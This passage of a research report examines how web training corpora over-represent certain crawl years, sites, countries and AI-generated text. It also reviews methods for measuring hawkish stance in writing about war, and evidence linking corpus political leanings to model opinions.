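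The team also applied the tense test directly to samples of OLMo 2's training data. In the first stage, a broad web corpus, the tense changed at 2017 by one counting method and at 2020 by a stricter one. In the second stage, a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, it changed at 2023 and 2024. These results indirectly suggest, again, that the text dates from the recent past. But the test uses only sentences that mention a year and would barely detect a small amount of text from 1914 or 1962.

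### What changes from one crawl year to the next

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) is the most thorough recent study of change over time in web corpora. It compares three corpora that different teams filtered from Common Crawl by different methods: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). It sorts the documents by crawl year and measures how far each year's documents differ from the first year's.

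All three corpora changed steadily. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved away from that of 2013, as did the mix of topics, which the team measured with the classifier built for Olmo 3. The team tracked meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to documents so that similar documents get similar numbers. The average embedding moved further from its 2013 position nearly every year. By the end, the drift inside one corpus was about as large as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM. So the choice of crawl years can matter as much as the choice between some corpora.

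Some of this change comes from the crawler rather than the web. The sharpest break in all three corpora was in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts (roughly, separate websites) doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. That year Common Crawl began to add pages within two links of the million most popular domains. *RedPajama* (2024), which documents another open corpus, reports that crawls from 2014 to 2017 contributed unusually few unique documents, probably because the crawler started from a different list of addresses. A researcher who compares text from 2015 and 2019 crawls is therefore comparing two ways of choosing websites as well as two years. Filtering is a less likely cause of the drift, since the average quality scores of FineWeb and DCLM hardly changed.

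Thomas and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect what a model learns. For every crawl year in each corpus they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, with the same design and training settings. They tested each model on text from its own year and from all the others. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they calculated the excess loss:

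$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Here $L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on text from year $s$ and tested on text from year $t$. For example, $\Delta L(2014, 2022)$ is how much worse the 2014 model predicts the 2022 crawl than the 2022 model does.

In all three corpora, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. Models also did worse on text from crawls made after their training data than on text from crawls made before it. One likely reason is that a 2022 crawl contains many pages that already existed in 2014, but a 2014 crawl contains nothing about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

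This is the best evidence so far that the date of training text affects a model when the size, design and amount of training stay the same. It doesn't show whether the date changes what a model says about war, because the team measured loss and didn't ask the models for opinions. Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, and a model could do badly on 2022 text merely because it has never seen the word "Covid".

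The main limitation is that these years are when pages were crawled, not when they were written. The "2014" model learned from pages that a crawler copied in 2014, which could have been written in 2014, 2005 or 1850. If every crawl contains a similar stock of old text, sorting by crawl year makes periods look more alike, and the true effect of publication date could be larger than the measured one. The changes in crawling have the opposite effect, because they add differences unrelated to when the text was written. A comparison that starts in 2013 also cannot show how Cold War text differs from today's text.

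Developers alter the mix of years again when they choose which crawls to use. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), a report on two European models, lists 60 crawl releases. Of these, 41 are from 2018 to 2021, including twelve from 2018, and only one is from 2014. These counts do not give each year's share of the text, because the early releases were often larger.

Counting a corpus's tokens by the year they were written would show which years it contains, but we found no published count of this kind for any large web corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of several corpora, comes closest. However, it counts documents by year rather than tokens, and most of the corpora record when a document was collected rather than when it was written.

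### Which sites the crawler favours

Communities are somewhat easier to measure than years, because every page has an address. Common Crawl's own selection comes first. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and main crawl engineer about how it works. For some years it relied mostly on lists of addresses that other companies donated, including the search engine blekko. Since 2017 it has ranked sites almost entirely by a measure called harmonic centrality. The usual formula for the score of a site $v$ is

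$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that leads from another site $u$ to $v$. A direct link adds 1 to the score, a route of two links adds 1/2, and so on. A newspaper with direct links from 100 sites and two-step routes from 1,000 more would get 600 points from them. A local peace group with 2 direct links and 50 two-step routes would get 27. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with high scores, and it copies more of their pages. It gives some extra priority to new addresses, but about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have been in earlier ones.

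Three researchers at the Common Crawl Foundation have worked out what this does to a crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, found that the pattern of repeat visits did not fit a model in which every site has the same chance of selection. It fitted better when they assumed a permanent core, which the crawler always reaches, and a changing remainder, which it reaches only in part. If the core is a fraction $\kappa$ of everything available and each crawl covers a fraction $c$ of the rest, the core's share of the crawl is

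$$\mu = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)c}$$

When a crawler captures all of a core set of pages but misses some of the rest of the web, the core is over-represented in the crawl. In an invented example where the core is 10% of the web and the crawler captures 20% of the rest, the core would make up 36% of the crawl. Combining many crawls may partly correct this, since deduplication removes repeated copies of the same pages.

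Most pages in Common Crawl come from small sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, divided its domains into six tiers by PageRank, a related measure that gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. In August 2026 the top four tiers, which include national newspapers, universities and government bodies, made up about 1% of domains and 29% of pages. The other 71% of pages came from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, which probably publish little about war. Institutions may therefore supply a much larger share of the text about war than of the corpus as a whole, but these figures cover all topics together.

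Language and country are the best-documented imbalances. English dominates the archive partly because, as Baack explains, the crawler runs on American infrastructure and multilingual sites tend to show it their English version. The most popular filtered corpora then remove all other languages. Dodge and colleagues traced 175,000 web addresses in C4 to the countries where their servers stood, and 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all three have very large English-speaking populations. A Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, so the gap in where writers live is probably smaller, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain all of it.

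The same audit contains the nearest thing to a direct count of military text. C4 has 33.9 million tokens from .mil, the domain of the American armed forces, and 1.2 million from .mod.uk, the domain of the British defence ministry and forces. This is a 28-to-1 advantage for the American side, but .mil still accounts for only about one token in 4,600. Sites of the US government in general supply much more, and the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera are all among the 25 largest sources. An American view of a conflict is thus easy to find in C4. Whether it is a hawkish view is a separate matter, since an American newspaper can publish both the case for an invasion and the case against it. (Studies of the political leaning of corpora bear on this more directly.)

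### What blocking and file limits remove

Some of the largest news outlets have since disappeared from new crawls. Baack reports that a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, tell Common Crawl not to crawl their sites, and it complies. Facebook and other large social networks opted out long before publishers began to worry about AI.

When publishers block crawlers, they change both which communities and which years a corpus contains. C4 dates from 2019 and still contains the New York Times, so a developer who uses it gets the paper's coverage of Iraq and Afghanistan. A developer who relies on crawls made after the block would have to get the paper's coverage of recent wars elsewhere. Publishers that sell subscriptions have the most to lose from free copying, while government broadcasters and advocacy groups usually want as many readers as possible. Recent crawls might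 therefore contain a larger share of writing meant to persuade. This is a guess based on incentives, and Baack's interviews don't provide numbers to test it.

Web corpora also lose long documents. Governments, think tanks and international organisations often publish their reports as PDFs, and Common Crawl stores only the first part of a large file. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and is now 5 MiB. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the loss using 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Other researchers had downloaded complete copies of the PDFs that the limit had cut short.

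The old limit had cut off 23% of the PDFs, which held 63% of the text. Software could recover little from the parts that the archive kept, because the information needed to read a PDF is often at the end of the file. One common program recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated files and another recovered 1.4%. Anyone who used the crawl alone therefore lost between 55% and 62% of all the text in the collection. Under the new limit, 6% of the same files and 30% of their text would still be at risk.

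This looks like a serious loss of policy writing, but Foppiano sorted the files by length and software, not by subject, so a long PDF could be a defence white paper, an arms-control report or a tax form. Old documents, such as a declassified memo from 1962, are probably at special risk because they are likely to be online as scans, and images take up much more space than text. If so, the limit makes corpora more recent as well as less official. It doesn't clearly make them more hawkish or more dovish, because plans for war and plans for disarmament are both long. Some developers avoid the problem by downloading the original files again. One large PDF corpus, FinePDFs, recovered about half of its damaged files this way.

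Foppiano's results also suggest that the other audits may mismeasure how much text each period or community supplies. PDFs of more than 50 pages were 5% of the documents in the collection but 54% of the text. Web pages vary less in length, but the C4 audit dated and located web addresses, giving a five-sentence notice the same weight as a book chapter. If older texts on the web tend to be longer, as books and official reports are, their share of addresses would understate their share of a model's training text.

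### Pages that no person wrote

Language models are a newer source of text in web corpora. Visokay and colleagues tested 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026 for AI-generated text. Because detectors make mistakes, they used two and estimated the error rates from labelled examples and from crawls made before AI-generated text was common. Correcting for these errors can change the results considerably. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human pages will give an estimate of 5% AI text for a crawl that has none.

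The corrected estimate is that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most central domains and 27.5% on the least central. Government and university sites had less such text than commercial ones, and English pages had more than pages in other languages.

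These are shares of pages before filtering. Filters evidently don't remove all such text, because Thomas and colleagues found the same sharp rise after ChatGPT's release in the filtered corpora FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. They also point out that the other trends they measured began well before 2022, so AI text cannot fully explain the drift, although it may have sped it up in recent years.

AI-written text creates a new problem for working out which periods a corpus reflects. If a model writes a page about the Cuban missile crisis in 2026, the page's publication date is correctly 2026, so better metadata would not help. But the model learned about the crisis from older text, and its post-training may have made it more cautious than the people who wrote that text. As such pages accumulate, a corpus may become more recent by publication date while more of its judgments are copied from earlier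 writing. Nobody has yet measured this for writing about war.

### Which imbalances are measured and which are assumed

Whether a group is over-represented depends on what the corpus is compared with. Web corpora heavily over-represent text from the United States relative to the world's population, or even to the world's English speakers. This has been measured, subject to the uncertainty about rented servers. Common Crawl over-represents well-linked sites relative to the web as a whole, which follows from its published method and the pattern of repeat visits. The corpora almost certainly over-represent the years since about 2010 relative to everything people have ever published, though the evidence for this comes from the ages of pages.

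The claim that matters most for hawkish models is Panda and Reddie's suggestion that writing about threats and resolve outweighs writing about compromise. The works they had in mind are largely from the Cold War. None of these audits identifies Cold War text or separates text about war from text about other subjects. The existing measurements make it unlikely that such writing is a large part of any web corpus, but they don't show whether it is a large part of what a model draws on when someone asks about nuclear escalation.

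The difference between those two shares could determine whether removing Cold War writers has a detectable effect. With the same 40-point gap between periods as in the earlier example, removing them would lower the predicted rate of force by 0.4 points if they supply 1% of the text that resembles a prompt, and by 10 points if they supply 25%. No wargame could detect a 0.4-point drop. The published data are compatible with both the 1% and the 25% figure.

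## How writing about war changes from one period to another

A period's share of a corpus can affect what a model says about war only if people in that period wrote about war differently. They may have written more about it, argued harder for fighting, or changed only which enemy they wrote about. Only arguing harder for fighting makes text more hawkish, and most of the common tools for studying old text measure this poorly.

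The easiest change to measure is the amount of text. According to Reset DOC's *The Current Wars in Iraq*, the Washington Post and the New York Times published 4,214 pieces about Iraq, Kuwait or Saudi Arabia in 98 days of 1990, or 43 a day, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. This count doesn't measure how many of the pieces supported or opposed the coming war.

### Counting words

The simplest measure is relative frequency, the number of times a word occurs per million words of text. Linguists often calculate it from the Corpus of Historical American English, which has about 400 million words from the 1810s to the 2000s. *Expanding horizons in historical linguistics* (Davies, 2012) describes this corpus. "Reds" is most frequent in the 1950s and peaks in 1953, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's hearings on communism were at their height. "Patriotism" falls from 21 occurrences per million words in the 1910s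 (482 in total) to 4.4 per million in the 1990s (123 in total).

Davies kept the mix of genres nearly constant, with fiction making up about half of the text from every decade, so that changes in word frequency would reflect changes in the language. Web corpora are not balanced this way. If most of a corpus's text from 2005 came from blogs and most of its text from 2020 came from news sites, word frequencies would differ even if nobody's opinions had changed.

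Keyness extends this to the whole vocabulary, by looking for every word that is unusually common in one period compared with another. Davies ranks words by the ratio of their frequencies. Among adjectives, "Iraqi" and "postwar" are near the top for 1970–2009 compared with 1870–1919. Another common measure is the log-likelihood statistic:

$$G^2 = 2\sum_i O_i \ln\frac{O_i}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is how often the word occurs in period $i$, and $E_i$ is how often it would occur if its frequency were the same in both periods. Suppose "war" occurs 600 times in a million words from one period and 400 times in a million from another. The expected count is 500 in each, so $G^2$ is about 40, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. (The test treats every occurrence as independent, so one long book about a war can make a difference look more certain than it is.)

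These counts would show that people wrote a lot about war in a given period, and which words they used. They wouldn't show which side anyone took, because "we must bomb them" and "we must never bomb them" both contain "bomb". They would also include metaphors. *At war or saving lives* examines how people applied the language of war and security to Covid-19, so a high count of war words in 2020 might well reflect writing about the pandemic rather than about a war.

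Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, give an idea of how many false matches to expect from a keyword search. They searched 8.5 million articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Chicago Tribune published between 1960 and 2025, and a deliberately broad list of words, from "war" and "missile" to "treaty" and "truce", matched 4.6 million of them. GPT-4o-mini then read the start of each match and scored it from 0 to 1 for geopolitical risk, meaning the danger of war, terrorism or serious tension between states. Only 1.2 million articles scored above zero, so about three quarters of the matches were not meaningfully about a current conflict.

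### Which words appear together

Collocation is the tendency of certain words to occur near each other. It gets closer to opinion than plain counts do, since "aggressive Russia" and "democratic Russia" suggest different attitudes. Researchers can rank pairs by raw frequency or by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

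Raw frequency favours common words such as "new". This measure, pointwise mutual information, favours distinctive pairs but is unreliable for rare ones.

In *Corpus-Based Study of the Perception of Russia in the American Discourse (1991-2021)*, Pozdnyakova and Suvorina (2021) listed the adjectives that most often come directly before "Russia" and sorted them by hand into positive, negative, neutral and historical. They report hardly any negative adjectives before 2014. "Aggressive" and "assertive" appear in 2014–2016, after Russia annexed Crimea, and the list for early 2021 has eight negative adjectives, including "revanchist" and "expansionist".

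The evidence for an apparent hardening toward Russia in 2014 is weak, because the negative adjectives appear in exactly the year the study's source changes. The data up to 2013 come from a corpus that mixes fiction, speech, magazines, academic writing and other genres, while the data from 2014 on come from online news. Some of the study's classifications are also debatable. It counts "resurgent" as positive, though an American who writes about a "resurgent Russia" is often giving a warning. It lists "punishing" as negative for 2017, but "punishing Russia" usually describes something done to Russia. The hardening may still be real, as anyone who followed the news after 2014 would expect, but this study adds little evidence for it.

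Even a well-made study of this kind would measure hostility to a country, not willingness to use force against it.

### Word embeddings

Word embeddings are like the document embeddings described earlier, but each word gets its own list of numbers, typically 50 to 300, based on the words around it. To study how word use changes, researchers train a separate set of embeddings on the text of each period and compare them. Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018), in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, mention Iraq and Syria, whose names became associated with "war" after fighting began there.

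The embeddings need aligning before anyone can compare them. Training starts from random numbers, so even two embeddings of the same text will have different axes, like two maps of one city with north pointing in different directions. A common solution is to find the rotation $R$ that brings one period's words as close as possible to the next period's:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert W_t R - W_{t+1} \rVert$$

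Each row of $W_t$ holds the numbers for one word in period $t$. The condition $R^\top R = I$ means that $R$ can rotate or reflect the whole set of words but not stretch it, so distances between words from the same period stay the same. The difference that remains for a word after this alignment estimates how much its use has changed.

Some of that difference is noise. Kutuzov and colleagues describe a test in which researchers shuffled texts from all the decades evenly across the time periods, so that no real change over time could remain. Several proposed "laws" of how meanings change still appeared in the shuffled data. A claim that the language of war changed after 2001 should be tested the same way.

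Embeddings have particular trouble measuring hawkishness, because people discuss war and peace in the same contexts. Lauretig (2019), in *Identification, Interpretability, and Bayesian Word Embeddings*, trained an embedding on 58 inaugural addresses by American presidents. "War" and "peace" were each among the words closest to the other, so a text full of words close to "war" could easily be a peace treaty.

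Lauretig's solution is to fix "war" at 1 and "peace" at −1 on one axis and see where the other words fall between or beyond them. A document's score is then the sum

$$B_d = \sum_w n_{dw}\, s_w$$

where $n_{dw}$ is how often word $w$ occurs in document $d$ and $s_w$ is its position on the axis. He applied this to declassified American diplomatic records from 1964 to 1966, averaged the scores over two-week periods, and compared them with hostile acts by the United States reported in the New York Times. More bellicose language in one fortnight went with more hostile acts in the next.

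The axis does seem to measure something real. But both series rose over those three years as US involvement in the Vietnam War grew, and two rising series will correlate even if neither affects the other. The score also measures vocabulary rather than the position a writer argues for. An adviser who wrote ten pages on why the war would be a disaster would use many words about war, and could easily score as more bellicose than one who recommended bombing in a paragraph.

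### Judging whole passages

Stance classification means deciding which side a passage favours. People can do this, or a model can with instructions. It is the only one of these methods that directly measures hawkishness, but its results depend heavily on the instructions.

Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, had student coders judge whether paragraphs from *Time* and *Newsweek* would have made an ordinary American reader of the time more or less inclined to favour military force. One paragraph that a coder rated hawkish described US marines entering the capital of the Dominican Republic while a woman muttered that she wished the Americans would take over. One rated dovish described the brutality of the Batista dictatorship in Cuba and the guerrillas who overthrew it. Neither paragraph states an opinion about American policy, and the dovish one contains more violence,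 so a count of violent words would probably have reversed the ratings.

The score for each crisis was

$$h = \frac{H - D}{H + D + N}$$

for $H$ hawkish, $D$ dovish and $N$ neutral paragraphs. The neutral paragraphs matter a great deal. With 8 hawkish, 2 dovish and 90 neutral paragraphs, $h$ is 0.06, but leaving out the neutral ones, as Ceron and colleagues do in the formula given earlier, makes it 0.6. Scores from studies that treat neutral text differently are not comparable.

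In most text-analysis papers, "hawkish" describes central bankers who favour higher interest rates to control inflation. A ready-made "hawkish/dovish" classifier was therefore probably trained on statements by the Federal Reserve, and the label it gave a speech about Taiwan would be meaningless. Searching a corpus for "hawkish" also mixes the two meanings. The word probably became more common in 2022, when interest rates rose rapidly and Russia invaded Ukraine, so the increase could reflect either event.

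Language models now make classification cheap. Iacoviello and Tong put the cost of scoring their articles at about $450. When they scored 1,050 articles themselves, their scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's, and between 0.78 and 0.85 in each decade. This is reassuring, although people and a model from the 2020s might misread an article from 1962 in the same way. The larger limitation for this report is that their index measures danger, so an editorial calling for air strikes and an editorial warning that air strikes would start a world war should both get high scores.

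### From the Gulf of Tonkin to Kosovo

Zaller and Chiu provide the most useful evidence on how hawkishness changes over time. They covered 42 crises between 1945 and 1999, from the Soviet takeover of Poland to the Kosovo war, and aimed for 25 paragraphs on each. Three coders rated the 35 crises up to the Gulf War, and their ratings agreed fairly well, with correlations of about 0.75. Only one coder rated the seven later crises.

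They published their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the average for the first 35 crises was 0.20, or mildly hawkish. Scores varied widely, even within the same magazines' coverage of the same war. Coverage of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, which led Congress to authorise the war in Vietnam, scored 0.76. Less than four years later, coverage of the 1968 Tet offensive, when communist forces attacked across South Vietnam, scored −0.38.

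Zaller and Chiu attribute much of this change to reporters following officials. The House of Representatives backed the Tonkin resolution unanimously, but only 16% of the speeches in Congress around Tet were hawkish. Across the original crises, the correlation between opinion in Congress and the slant of the magazines was 0.63. Military setbacks and long-running crises also made coverage more dovish. Zaller and Chiu acknowledge that the correlation alone does not prove that reporters follow politicians, because politicians may follow the press or both may react to the same events.

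If one decade can contain both 0.76 and −0.38, then knowing that a text is from the 1960s is a poor guide to its stance. Two corpora with equal amounts of text from that decade could differ sharply in stance because one has more from 1964 and the other more from 1968.

Accounts of the same event also differ by publication date, as with the speech from 1962 and the later commentary on it. *Time* and *Newsweek* vividly described the second North Vietnamese attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, with boats firing automatic weapons and American jets strafing them, but the attack never happened. A corpus with the original articles contains a case for retaliation, while one with later histories of the same night contains a warning about false reports.

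Magazine coverage of crises with communist enemies was on average no more hawkish than coverage of other crises, but it was more extreme in both directions and followed Congress much more closely. When Zaller and Chiu adjusted for opinion in Congress, setbacks and other circumstances, a communist enemy did make coverage more hawkish, so journalists may have been more willing to support force against communists in otherwise similar crises. In the 1990s the magazines became more independent of Congress. For example, they supported intervention in Haiti in 1994 although 81% of speeches in Congress opposed it.

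None of this refutes Panda and Reddie's argument about nuclear strategy, which concerns Schelling and Kahn, not *Newsweek*. But it does mean that their argument can't be extended to everything Americans wrote about war between 1945 and 1991.

### After September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led people to write more about terrorism. Hart, Chiu and Epstein (2024) studied Google's collection of millions of scanned books in *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books*. In American, British and Spanish-language books, the word "terrorism" became two to three times as common in the years after the attacks as it had been just before, and it stayed more common for over a decade.

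It is unclear whether the books also became more hawkish. The use of four words for fear, including "afraid" and "terrified", changed little at first and then rose quickly from 2006. Hart and colleagues interpret this as a delayed effect of the attacks. But the increase was much larger than after the outbreak of the First World War or the attack on Pearl Harbor, which makes it more likely that something else contributed, such as a change in which books Google scanned. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of books shifts over time. Their dictionary of moral language shows another weakness of word lists, since it counts "war" as a sign of loyalty and "top gun" as a sign of respect for authority.

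Studies of the Iraq war examine news coverage directly, but mostly on television, which supplies little of the text in a web corpus. The political scientists Matt Guardino and Danny Hayes examined all 908 stories about Iraq that ABC and CBS broadcast between August 2002 and the invasion in March 2003. Of the quotations in those stories, 34% supported the war, 35% were neutral and 30% opposed it, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. The formula above gives these figures a score of only 0.04.

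Yet Guardino and Hayes concluded that the coverage as a whole favoured the war, according to Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). This was because nearly all the support came from the Bush administration and nearly all the opposition from foreigners, while American anti-war groups and opposition Democrats received very little coverage. In their later book *Influence from Abroad* (2013), Hayes and Guardino argue that the foreign critics did influence American opinion.

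For a language model, this pattern may matter more than the average. Those transcripts contain about as much opposition to the war as support, but a model trained on them could also learn that Americans support it and foreigners oppose it. The model might then answer differently when prompted to act as an American adviser than as a French one. A single score for the corpus would not reveal this difference.

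Once the invasion began, networks covered the war heavily, but most of the coverage took no explicit side. Sean Aday and Steven Livingston of George Washington University found that most networks, including Al Jazeera, kept a neutral tone in about 90% of their coverage. Fox News was the exception, with nearly 40% of its stories favouring the American war effort. The networks concentrated on weapons and tactics and largely ignored diplomacy. This is probably the clearest example of why frequent mention of war is not support for it, since a word count would rate these broadcasts as very warlike even though most of them were neutral.

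Even neutral text may affect what a model says about war. If the training data contains thousands of reports on how to conduct an air campaign and few on how to negotiate, the model could be more likely to suggest military options. This effect would be separate from that of hawkish opinion, and stance scores would not measure it.

By 2007 the tone was gloomier. Pew Research Center (2007) found that 16% of the Iraq stories it studied gave a pessimistic assessment of the war, 8% a balanced one and 5% an optimistic one. A pessimistic assessment was not necessarily dovish, since hawks who wanted more troops in Iraq also thought the war was going badly. Farnsworth and Lichter found a similar swing in network news coverage of President Bush, which was relatively positive in the months after September 2001 and during the invasion, and highly critical at many other times. Coverage therefore varied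 within the years from 2001 to 2008, as it did within the 1960s.

### Different enemies

Researchers can most reliably measure changes in who the enemy is. *The geopolitical threat index* (Trubowitz and Watanabe, 2021) uses summaries of New York Times articles from 1861 to 2017 to estimate which countries Americans regarded as threats, and its results match the periods of high and low threat that historians identify. Iacoviello and Tong had GPT-4o-mini identify who started hostilities and who was the target in up to 1,000 articles on each of four crises. The central pair in 1962 was the United States and the Soviet Union. The main initiator was Iraq in 1990–91, Afghanistan in 2001–02 and Russia in 2022–23.

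Embeddings can track such changes year by year. In *Temporal dynamics of semantic relations in word embeddings*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2017) trained an embedding on news from 1994 and updated it with each following year's news until 2010. They learned a mapping from places to the armed groups fighting there, then applied it to the next year's embedding. The correct group was the first guess 37% of the time and among the first ten 63% of the time. With a separate, unaligned embedding for each year, these figures were 0.4% and 1.8%. News text therefore contains detailed information about who is fighting where, and even a very simple model can learn it.

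A corpus can look harsher in one period than in another only because it covers a new enemy. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, shows how to separate a change in subject from a change in language. It compared passages about Jews with passages on other subjects from the same pieces of propaganda. If the language had changed in both, the cause would have been a general change in style. The same comparison would work for American writing about Russia or China, with articles about other countries from the same newspapers as the control.

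None of these studies gives separate figures for coverage of China, a serious gap given how often people test models on a war over Taiwan. Almost all of the evidence is also American. Windsor (2022), in *Bias in Text Analysis for International Relations Research*, criticizes the field for relying too much on English and Western sources. Different communities can write about the same months very differently, so a period has no single stance. For example, Pacific Forum found that the Russian press became more negative about Ukraine in October 2021, over four months before the full-scale invasion.

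### The average stance of a corpus

These quantities can be combined into an average for all the text about war in a corpus:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, v_i\, h_i}{\sum_i p_i\, v_i}$$

For each period $i$, $p_i$ is its share of the corpus's tokens, $v_i$ is the share of those tokens that are about war, and $h_i$ is the average hawkishness of the text about war, from −1 (dovish) to 1 (hawkish). The values in this example are invented:

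| Period | $p$ | $v$ | $h$ | $p \times v$ | $p \times v \times h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.0040 | 0.00120 |
| 2009–2016 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.0070 | 0 |
| 2017–2025 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0165 | 0.00165 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.0275 | 0.00285 |

Dividing 0.00285 by 0.0275 gives $S \approx 0.104$, which is slightly hawkish. The years 2001–2008 account for 10% of the corpus, but 15% of its text about war and 42% of the last column's total.

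The three kinds of change affect $S$ differently. If people had written twice as much about war in 2009–2016 without changing their views, $S$ would fall to 0.083, because the additional text is neutral. If they had written the same amount but with an average hawkishness of 0.10, $S$ would rise to 0.129. If they had only replaced one enemy with another, $S$ would stay at 0.104, although a model trained on that text might take a different side.

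Real values of $h$ would be hard to compare across periods. Zaller and Chiu defined hawkishness relative to each crisis. In one crisis the doves wanted diplomacy and the hawks wanted military aid, while in another the doves wanted aid and the hawks wanted troops. A score of zero could therefore stand for different policies in 1954 and 1999. Comparing periods requires a fixed scale, such as whether the writer supports talks, sanctions, military aid or an attack. Events also affect $h$. Writers with unchanged principles will call for force more often in a year when someone has attacked their country, so a difference in $h$ does not show that attitudes to war have changed.

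Iacoviello and Tong's model cost about $0.0001 per article, so a rough estimate for a real corpus, made by scoring a million pages on a fixed scale of this kind, would cost about $100 if the excerpts were equally short. Finding out when people wrote those pages would be much harder.

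## Whether opinions in the data match opinions in the model

Researchers could score large corpora for hawkishness and check whether models trained on the more hawkish ones give more hawkish answers. Nobody has done this for war, but researchers have made a similar comparison for other political issues. Others have asked a model the same question in several languages, on the theory that a question in Turkish draws on text from a different community than one in English.

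### Political stances in four corpora

Ceron and colleagues made the most complete comparison of data and models, using three models whose pretraining data is public and does not overlap. Olmo 3 was trained mostly on Dolma 3, then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Pythia, the oldest of the three, was trained on the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books and other sources.

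The team drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others, leaving out code and mathematics, and discarded those that were not in English. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus:

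| Corpus | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the method recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had already labelled. Olmo 3's post-training data contained less political content, but that content leaned further left, with ratios of 6.28 for the example conversations and 4.46 for the pairs of better and worse answers. These ratios don't tell us much about opinions on war, since both the left and the right have hawks and doves.

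The stances on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, immigration and policing, are more useful. A language model judged whether each document supported (S) or opposed (O) each policy, and the team scored every corpus on each policy with the formula $(S-O)/(S+O)$. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting advice questionnaires, which help voters compare their views with those of the parties. This gave each model eight scores to compare with the eight scores of its training data. A high correlation means that the model most favours the policies its training documents most favour.

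| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after answer pairs | Those pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished model | The same pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
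| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven rows are versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent confirmations. The intervals are wide because eight issues make a small sample. The standard formula for such an interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $n$ is the number of issues. A correlation of 0.88 gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.98 with 8 issues, and 0.83 to 0.92 with 100. Pythia's interval includes zero, so its correlation is not statistically significant. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

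### Correlation and cause

The result of Ceron and colleagues is only an association, and the corpora are so alike that a model matches another model's corpus about as well as its own. The average correlation between the stances of any two corpora was 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and the Pile it was 0.997. Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91, although its developers never trained it on the Pile.

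To see why this matters, write the stance of model $k$ on issue $i$ as

$$m_{ki} = a_i + b\,d_{ki} + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

where $d_{ki}$ is the stance of the model's corpus, $b$ is the effect of that stance, $a_i$ covers anything else that makes models in general favour the policy, and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is noise. If $d_{ki}$ is nearly the same for every corpus, the data can't separate $b$ from $a_i$. A large $b$ with no $a_i$ would produce the same high correlations as a large $a_i$ with no $b$.

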